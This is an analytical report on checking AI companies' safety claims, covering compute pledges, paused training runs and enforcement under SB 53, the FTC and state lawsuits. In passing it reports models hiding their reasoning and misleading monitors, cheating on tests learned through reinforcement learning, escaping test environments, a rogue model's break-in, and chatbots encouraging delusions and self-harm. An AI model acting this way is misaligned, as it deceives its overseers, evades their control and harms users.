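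If they are right, AI companies sound more worried about the danger in private than in public, as Coxon describes. Many critics would expect the opposite, because they suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Coxon's account is less of an accusation than the headlines implied. He said he didn't believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, but he feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept more risk, as eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* explains. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described an earlier report, commissioned by the US government, in which workers at leading companies raised similar concerns.

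The broadest account so far is an Axios report of 24 November 2026, which cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that many employees doubted the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some of those models had hidden how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that staff had found it difficult or even impossible to keep the systems under control in some tests.

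Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* identifies two technical worries. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so it can teach the model to cheat on them. Models also increasingly conceal their reasoning, which removes one of the main ways to catch the cheating. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, some wanted training to stop, and others debated keeping future models for internal use only.

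OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company denied in its reply that staff had these doubts.

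Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The account is therefore good evidence that serious doubts exist, but not of how many people share them. Inc. Russia adds that outsiders can't judge the danger themselves while the models' characteristics remain secret. They can still compare the replies with the companies' later conduct. Six days after the article, Anthropic announced that it was moving its next training run to January. OpenAI had already reported, on 18 November, that it had halted some training and delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

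The doubts also matter for each company's published position. Anthropic's arguments that risk is low rest partly on tests of its models. If the staff who run those tests no longer trust the explanations they get, the company should say so in its next risk report. A report that expressed more confidence than the company's researchers feel would be a much more serious mismatch than the private fears Coxon described.

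### Promised and measured computing power

Safety research uses chips that could otherwise train or run products, so the share of computing power a company gives to safety should reveal its priorities better than an essay does. But the published percentages are shares of very different things.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Those two qualifications make the promise much smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that July. The team would get 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2025, the team's share would be 1% of that year's total, or 5 units, while anyone who remembered only "20% of its computing power" would expect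 100.

OpenAI apparently didn't provide even the smaller amount. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's share had never come close to 20%. Leike resigned that month, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disputed the charge. After he resigned, it dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

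This looks like a broken promise, though OpenAI could say that other teams' work counts towards it, because the pledge was to a research problem over four years. But OpenAI published no running total, so nobody outside the company could check that defence. The company also chose the pledge's wording, which is hard to enforce because it came with no agreed way of counting.

Anthropic has never made a comparable promise, but it has published a measurement showing that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of safety research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads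 a quarter of work* that Anthropic called the figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

| Figure | Share of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% (July 2023) | Computing power secured by that date, spread over four years | A promise for work on controlling superintelligent AI |
| Anthropic, 6% (July 2026) | Computing power for AI research in one week | Measured safety research |
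| Anthropic, 12% (July 2026) | Computing power for research by AI agents in the same week | Measured safety research |
| OpenAI, 20% (August 2026) | Computing power for running the models under watch | Estimated extra cost of monitoring them |

The two 20% figures are unrelated. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* warns that OpenAI's 2026 figure doesn't mean the company devotes a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

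Anthropic's 6% excludes the chips that serve customers. A company that uses 600 chips for customers, 376 for capability research and 24 for safety research can truthfully report its safety share as 6% of research or 2.4% of the total. The share of research can also change while the amount of safety work stays the same. If the company started a training run that needed another 400 chips, the share would fall from 6% to 3%, then return to 6% when the run was paused. Anthropic chose a one-week period, which is too short to average out these changes.

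Computing power is an incomplete measure of effort on safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. That is true, and it is a reason for companies to publish staff numbers and spending alongside computing figures.

Outside auditors could make these numbers more useful. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips perform, with the user, model, data and hours, and then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. They expect companies under pressure to exploit the categories, for example by relabelling work, and argue that better auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, but if they mean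 percentage points, the error would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

Counting teams is an even less reliable guide. OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In August, the *Financial Times* reported that it had also dissolved the Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each risk now report to its head of safety. Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation. Outsiders need to know whether the same people still do the work and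 can still block a release, and they can't tell that from a team's name.

### Two actions that cost something

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It didn't release one to everyone until June. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

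Outsiders can verify the restriction. The Blaze lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and commentators described the arrangement at the time. The reason for the restriction is harder to verify. The Blaze recalls that in 2019 OpenAI called a much weaker model, GPT-2, too risky to release. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research non-profit Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. So the danger that Anthropic cited was at least partly real.

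The sacrifice may have been smaller than four months of lost sales. A company can keep much of the research advantage by using a model internally while withholding it from customers, as Anthropic does with Model 2. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic had enough chips in April to serve the model widely. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have sold wider access sooner, and the decision fits what Anthropic says about itself. No written promise required Anthropic to limit access, since the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

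OpenAI's August pause is harder to confirm because almost everything known about it comes from OpenAI. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". On 1 September, it reported that it had restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

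*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collects sceptical reactions to OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models. Some commentators suspected marketing, and others asked how outsiders could tell a pause for safety from a training run that had gone badly. The article also reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. This pressure made a voluntary delay more expensive, and therefore more convincing, but it also gave OpenAI a motive to find a respectable explanation for slow progress. Altman said the next model would still arrive soon and the pause would affect later ones, so customers would see no immediate effect.

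Some details favour OpenAI's account. Its own rules required action once Astra might be Critical, it gave the date it reached that view, and it moved safety research to the new secure systems first. It also admitted that its monitoring had missed a real attack, which it would not have needed to do if it were inventing an excuse. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore couldn't have expected its main rival to stop too.

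The best confirmation would be OpenAI's existing logs of chip use, which would show whether the large run stopped, for how long, and whether the chips went to safety work or another product.

### Weighing an internal document

How people describe a risk in internal messages depends partly on their job and who they are writing to. Hecht was a senior scientist warning colleagues about a risk to their company, so he had reason to put the objection strongly. An engineer asking for more chips has a similar reason to stress the danger, while a manager reporting to the board has reason to play it down. The date matters too, since people usually write more frankly before a scandal than in the week after it.

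Whether a statement reflects a company's position or an employee's opinion depends on whether the company authorized it. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is his own. Meta's chatbot rules are much stronger evidence of the company's position because its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Anthropic's draft bill falls in between because company lobbyists circulated it but called it language for discussion.

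A document is also stronger evidence if somebody acted on it. An ignored warning can be worse for a company than no warning, because it shows that managers knew of the risk. But organisations rightly reject many proposals, and a memo suggesting that the company skip a safety test proves little if the company ran the test. The reply, budget or launch approval that followed can show what the company did.

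That next document is often missing. For example, a plaintiff may quote an alarming email without the reply, or a company may publish its incident report but withhold the earlier warnings. Before drawing a conclusion, a reader should work out which records would exist if the accusation were false, such as a signed approval or a log of chip use, and check whether the company has been willing to show them.

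## When a misleading safety statement breaks the law

If outsiders suspect that a company has misdescribed its safety work, they usually can't force the company to hand over test results or logs of chip use. A government lawyer often can, if the description may have broken a law. California's SB 53 covers statements about catastrophic risk, consumer-protection law covers claims that affect what people buy or use, and securities law protects investors. Most of what companies say to lawmakers falls outside all of these laws.

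### What SB 53 requires and forbids

SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company chooses most of the content but must then follow it. If it skips a test that its framework requires, it breaks the law even if it never says anything false about the test.

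The law also forbids any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. The legislature didn't define "materially". It didn't limit the ban to official documents, so a statement in an interview or a blog post could break the law too.

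The law makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely called a model safe without looking at the test results might fail the reasonableness requirement. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework and left out a required safeguard would still have failed to comply.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. OpenAI's reported revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, so it takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes. The state could allege several violations, but the law doesn't explain how to count them. The penalty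 clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without risking this fine.

The state first has to find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state relying on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Large developers do have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and the public has no right to see them. Cease, Weaver and colleagues report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025) that the Attorney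 General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", who would at least know what information to request.

An investigator also needs to know what a framework required on a particular day. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times between March and July 2026, according to the change log in *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such documents. The March revision changed the risk tiers in all of the framework's four categories. When the researchers collected the July version, the three earlier ones were no longer available on the host site. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a company to keep old versions online. The Attorney General could demand them, but a journalist would need a copy that someone else had saved.

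A change to a voluntary policy can quickly lead to a change in an enforceable one. According to the same log, Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research in the Responsible Scaling Policy, then changed the compliance framework to match sixteen days later.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI have failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law. Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*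 (2026).

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could find a skipped test that outsiders would never hear about. But outsiders would learn much less from the audit if the company's framework promised only "appropriate" testing.

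The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If OpenAI kept earning $6.7 billion a quarter, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $800 million. The Act has no equivalent of SB 53's general ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it gives the regulator more protection from misleading statements than it gives readers of a company's blog.

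### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, one level below Critical. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required. The dispute was the first public test of the law, and Nolan (2026) reported it for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

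#### The wording

The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, the risk that the model itself might deceive the company or sabotage its work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table with one column for the risks at each level and another for the safeguards. For models that are High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no other condition.

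The condition OpenAI relies on is in the risk column, where the company describes how a model might get around its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

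The rest of the framework gives this reading some support. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and tells staff to start from the ways harm could happen. If only an autonomous model could cause a particular harm, a model without autonomy may not need the matching safeguard.

But the condition doesn't appear in the column of instructions for staff. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says a model with High capabilities in any tracked category should have a "misalignment" safeguards report. That line is in an entry on long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could say it too applies only to autonomous models. Read literally, the line would also have covered the models OpenAI had been treating as High in biology since July 2025. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". His reading is more natural, though OpenAI's is possible.

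The two readings may differ less in practice than the accusation suggests. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a company could make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. So even if the critics' reading is right, OpenAI could have tried to satisfy the requirement with a report arguing that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI's own reading didn't require the report, though the company told Nolan that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy.

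#### Whether the model was autonomous

Such a report would have been hard to write because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that it was still making discoveries after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage attacks.

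OpenAI treated its uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. On autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

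OpenAI probably didn't have them. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It published that admission on the day it released the model, so it is hard to argue that it was hiding the weakness.

#### What California would have to prove

The state could accuse OpenAI of making a misleading statement about compliance, of failing to comply, or both. OpenAI has a decent defence against the first charge, because it disclosed its interpretation and could argue that the interpretation was sincere and reasonable. Sincerity wouldn't excuse a failure to comply, and a court hearing the second charge would have to decide what the framework meant.

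Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, and they tend to interpret an unclear penal rule in the defendant's favour. These principles can conflict under SB 53, because the defendant may have drafted the rule. If a court accepted whatever meaning a company gave its framework after a release, the duty to comply would mean little. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. That would have been easy, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

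The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the document it identifies as its SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, until 28 May. Anthropic had named its SB 53 document before the law took effect. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding. In the reply that Nolan quotes, OpenAI disputed how to read that policy and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but it didn't deny that the law applied to the policy. The law had required OpenAI to have a published framework since 1 January, so if the Preparedness Framework wasn't that framework, OpenAI would have to point to another one.

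The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The state has to sue to collect a penalty, so the public would know if it decided to punish OpenAI. But the state might drop the matter without announcing it, which could leave the public without an official interpretation of the disputed wording.

### The federal test for deception

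The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public about almost any product. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if

1. it is likely to mislead consumers,
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product.

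The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so an honest mistake can be deceptive under federal law even if SB 53 might excuse it.

OpenAI says in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that network access is off by default when its coding agent runs in the cloud. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had released a version with access on by default, customers would believe something false, because they could reasonably take such a plain technical statement literally. The error would matter to them because an agent with network access could leak their private code. The statement would meet all three parts of the test even if an engineer had left the setting on by accident.

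OpenAI also writes that "We build for safety at every step", and it is hard to say what would make this false. Courts usually treat such language as puffery, as they do in securities cases, so the FTC would have to show that reasonable people took it to mean something more specific, such as that every release had passed a safety test. But the same sentence might imply that protections for teenagers worked if it appeared beside a list of them on a page for parents.

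The FTC can't always act on a promise just because it is specific. The disputed promise about misalignment safeguards is fairly specific, but few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker controls the copies its staff use, so the FTC would have trouble showing that the promise was material. Safety frameworks contain many commitments like this, which protect the public more than they protect customers. SB 53 is more useful here because it doesn't require a statement to have affected anyone's purchase.

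The FTC has also acted against a company that changed its promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it to marketers. It later changed its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it had already collected. In 2004, the FTC charged that applying the policy retroactively was unfair, and Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Gateway's customers had handed over their information under the old terms, but people who trusted an AI company's old safety policy usually haven't handed over anything, so an open change that applies only to future models would be much harder to challenge.

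A first deception case usually ends in an order the company must follow, and the large fines come if the company breaks it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011, then paid $5 billion in 2019 over accusations that it had violated that settlement. The agency's first case against an AI company could therefore matter more for the rules it imposed than for any money it collected.

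### The federal investigation and the state lawsuits

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC was looking into possible consumer-protection violations and sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

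The FTC can subpoena information without showing that anyone broke the law. The documents could still be very informative, because the agency could compare what staff wrote at the time with the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic have each published of their models breaking out of test environments. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the Trump administration since February, which gives the company some reason to suspect the agency's motives, but the investigation also covers OpenAI.

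Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states have yet to prove these claims. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

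To prove misrepresentation, the states will need to show what OpenAI told the public, what a reasonable parent would have understood by it, and how the model behaved. Proving that ChatGPT harmed someone wouldn't be enough. A company that plainly warned users that its chatbot gives bad medical advice could still be responsible for an injury, but it would be harder to accuse of lying about the danger. And if a company told parents that its protections worked when its own tests showed they often failed, the claim could be deceptive before any child was hurt.

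"Safe" is more definite than "we build for safety at every step", but it doesn't mean nothing will ever go wrong. A parent might accept a chatbot that mishandles one in a million conversations about self-harm but reject one that mishandles one in fifty. OpenAI's reply doesn't show whether its chatbot is safe enough, because even the best protections in the industry could be inadequate. The company's internal test results would be much better evidence, and it may have to disclose them in the lawsuits.

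### Does liability make companies more truthful or more vague?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to check their claims and to make fewer of them, because both help them avoid making false statements.

Privacy policies offer the longest record of how companies respond to liability for false statements. For years, most American websites had no general duty to publish a policy, but the FTC could act if a published one was false, so the safest legal advice was to promise little. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) examined more than a million policies from two decades and found that they had doubled in length and become harder to read. Liability may have caused this, but websites also came to collect far more data and so had more to describe.

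The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires companies' privacy policies to cover certain subjects, with heavy fines for violations. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2020), Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues compared 6,278 policies from before and after the law took effect. The later versions were longer, covered more practices and were more specific on average. But some companies covered more subjects by writing about them less specifically.

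A law that only punishes false statements therefore seems more likely to produce vague documents than one that also specifies what companies must disclose. SB 53 is somewhere between the two. It lists ten subjects a framework must cover, but a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one.

The early evidence from AI companies looks similar. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the largest developers published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

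OpenAI's compliance framework is the clearest example of covering more risks in less detail. It has more risk categories than the Preparedness Framework, but for the tier that contains the High cybersecurity ability, it lists no specific safeguards and says only that OpenAI will apply "appropriate" ones. It also omits the requirement that caused the February dispute, so that dispute couldn't arise again in the same form. OpenAI published the framework less than four months after the Midas Project's accusation. The timing doesn't show that the accusation shaped the text, since OpenAI also had to satisfy the EU and OpenAI's lawyers would have been cautious anyway.

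The change soon affected a second dispute. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Calvin and Johnston as saying that the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in appeared to have reached the Critical level. The new document omits OpenAI's promise to halt development at that level, so California would have had difficulty enforcing the promise even if Calvin and Johnston were right.

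Fines alone can't explain this caution. A company that thought it had a 10% chance of breaking a precise promise would face an expected fine of $100,000, even at the maximum of $1 million. A lawsuit that exposed its internal messages could do much more damage, and so could a headline calling it the first company to break the law.

There is also some evidence that the law encourages candour. OpenAI explained its reading of the disputed wording about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, in the system card for the first model to which the wording applied. Until then, nobody outside the company could have known that it read an unconditional requirement as a conditional one. Liability gave OpenAI a good reason to explain its reading, though it might have done so without the law.

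In the forum discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one contributor worried that companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence is the safest course. The good-faith exception should protect most sincere warnings, and companies have continued to discuss the risk publicly. Amodei, for example, published his warning about AI models taking over the internet more than eight months after SB 53 took effect. The law may have had more effect on less prominent statements, such as a technical post that an engineer wanted to publish but a lawyer advised against.

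### Statements the law hardly reaches

SB 53 is better at stopping a company from lying about its voluntary policy than at making the company follow it. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it probably wouldn't violate SB 53's duty to comply, which applies to its compliance framework. But if it then falsely said it had kept the promise, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

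Forecasts and opinions are difficult to challenge under any of these laws. The good-faith exception protects an executive who says that AI will probably be safe, or that it may kill everyone, if the view is sincere and reasonable. SB 53 also partly exempts work for the government. It excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so it would help little in a dispute over what the Pentagon may do with a model.

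Lobbying is the largest gap in these laws. Most lobbying consists of proposals, which aren't true or false. Anthropic's draft bill may have been weaker than its public position, but asking for a weak law doesn't misstate a fact about its models. Trade associations and super PACs aren't AI developers, so SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't cover them even when developers pay for their campaigns. The FTC's test is about consumers' choices of products, so it doesn't cover statements meant to influence a senator's vote.

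The US Constitution also protects the right to petition the government. In 1961, the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to railway companies that had campaigned for laws against their trucking competitors, even though the railways had disguised their publicity as the views of independent groups. Courts have since extended this protection to other kinds of claims. The federal law against false statements covers congressional investigations, but not most ordinary lobbying.

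A false factual claim about catastrophic risk in a letter to Congress might still violate SB 53, because the ban covers statements to any audience. But a case over Anthropic's letter, which blamed its models' escapes on "misconfiguration", would face several obstacles. California would have to show that the letter concerned catastrophic risk and was materially misleading. Anthropic could reply that it believed the explanation, with good reason, when it wrote the letter, and that the U.S. Constitution protected what it told Congress.
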